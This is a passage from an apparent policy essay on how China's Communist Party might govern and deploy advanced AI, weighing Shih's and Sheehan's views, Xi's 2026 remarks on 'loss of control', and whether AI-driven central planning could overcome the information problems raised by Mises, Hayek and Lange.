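### Would the party trust a very capable AI?

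Shih thinks the party fears that somebody, inside or outside China, will use advanced AI to take its power. He points to a speech at Davos in which Ding said China should not go all out on AI before it had developed the brakes. Shih is almost certain that DeepSeek already has people who can shut its systems down if the party asks. He expects Beijing to put such people in every agency and company that uses powerful AI, and to keep humans checking the AI's output.

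Sheehan thinks outsiders exaggerate Xi's role. Most decisions about AI are too detailed for senior leaders, who can stop something they dislike but usually have no opinion. Companies and academics supply many of the ideas. When officials wanted to regulate deepfakes, for example, Tencent published reports promoting the more neutral term "deep synthesis", which ended up in the regulation's title.

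If Shih is right, China might train models as fast as its chips allow but be slow to put them to use. A three-month security review holds up little progress today, but during an intelligence explosion it could hold up the equivalent of several years of progress at the old rate. If Sheehan is right, companies and cities can try new uses without waiting for Xi, which speeds up adoption. But they also spread chips over many projects, which slows a sprint to AGI.

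The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Sheehan mostly describes how policy works now, while Shih describes what would happen if AI threatened the party. Xi's language has moved closer to Shih's account. On 8 July 2026 he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). Later that month he told a conference in Shanghai that China must keep refining its measures against "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist, says this was his first known mention of that risk in relation to AI specifically.

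*Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) warns that in Chinese policy, losing control of AI can mean losing state or industrial control as well as human control. In the speech, Xi also repeated his support for open-source AI. Officials and companies will quote whichever parts suit them. So although the speech makes strict rules easier to justify, it does not show that Beijing is ready to slow down.

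### Could AI replace what repression destroys?

A repressive country loses talented people and honest information, and AI could replace some of both. Human researchers may leave for a country with a free press or a safer place to raise children, but AI systems that do research cannot emigrate. Beraja and colleagues found that contracts with Chinese police helped facial-recognition companies produce more software, so repression can coexist with innovation in at least one field.

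However, AI systems that do research need chips to run. If the United States has about eight times China's compute, it can run about eight times as many of these systems. China's large supply of human talent makes up for some of its chip shortage today, but AI would make that talent less valuable. Losing human researchers would therefore set China back unless the party first got enough chips to replace them with AI.

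The debate over whether central planners can get the information they need began before computers. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners without market prices could not tell which uses of steel or labour were worth their cost. Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle this week, and that prices let people act on it without reporting it to anyone. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1960s that a computer could solve the planners' equations faster than a market could.

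One difficulty with Lange's answer was the size of the calculation. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi imagined a computer that could plan an economy with 12 million products in one second. If the time needed grew as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, tracking each product at a thousand combinations of place and date would take 1,000^3.5 seconds, or about a thousand years. Planners using AI could avoid much of this computation by accepting approximate answers, as large companies do when they plan their supply chains. But those companies can use market prices, and they can go bankrupt if they plan badly.

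False reports are a harder problem. Soviet managers, for example, got easier targets by understating what their factories could make. AI could help by reading sensors and running machines directly, so that fewer managers could misreport. But even if the reports were accurate, somebody would have to decide what the economy should produce, and people who are afraid to complain cannot tell planners what they want.

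Central planning with AI would probably work best for power stations, robots and weapons, because the state is the customer and can count what it gets. It would work less well for consumer goods and for inventions that planners haven't anticipated. Since military and industrial strength matter more for dominance than consumer choice, a totalitarian China with plenty of chips and reliable AI could be poorer than a freer China and still be a more dangerous rival.
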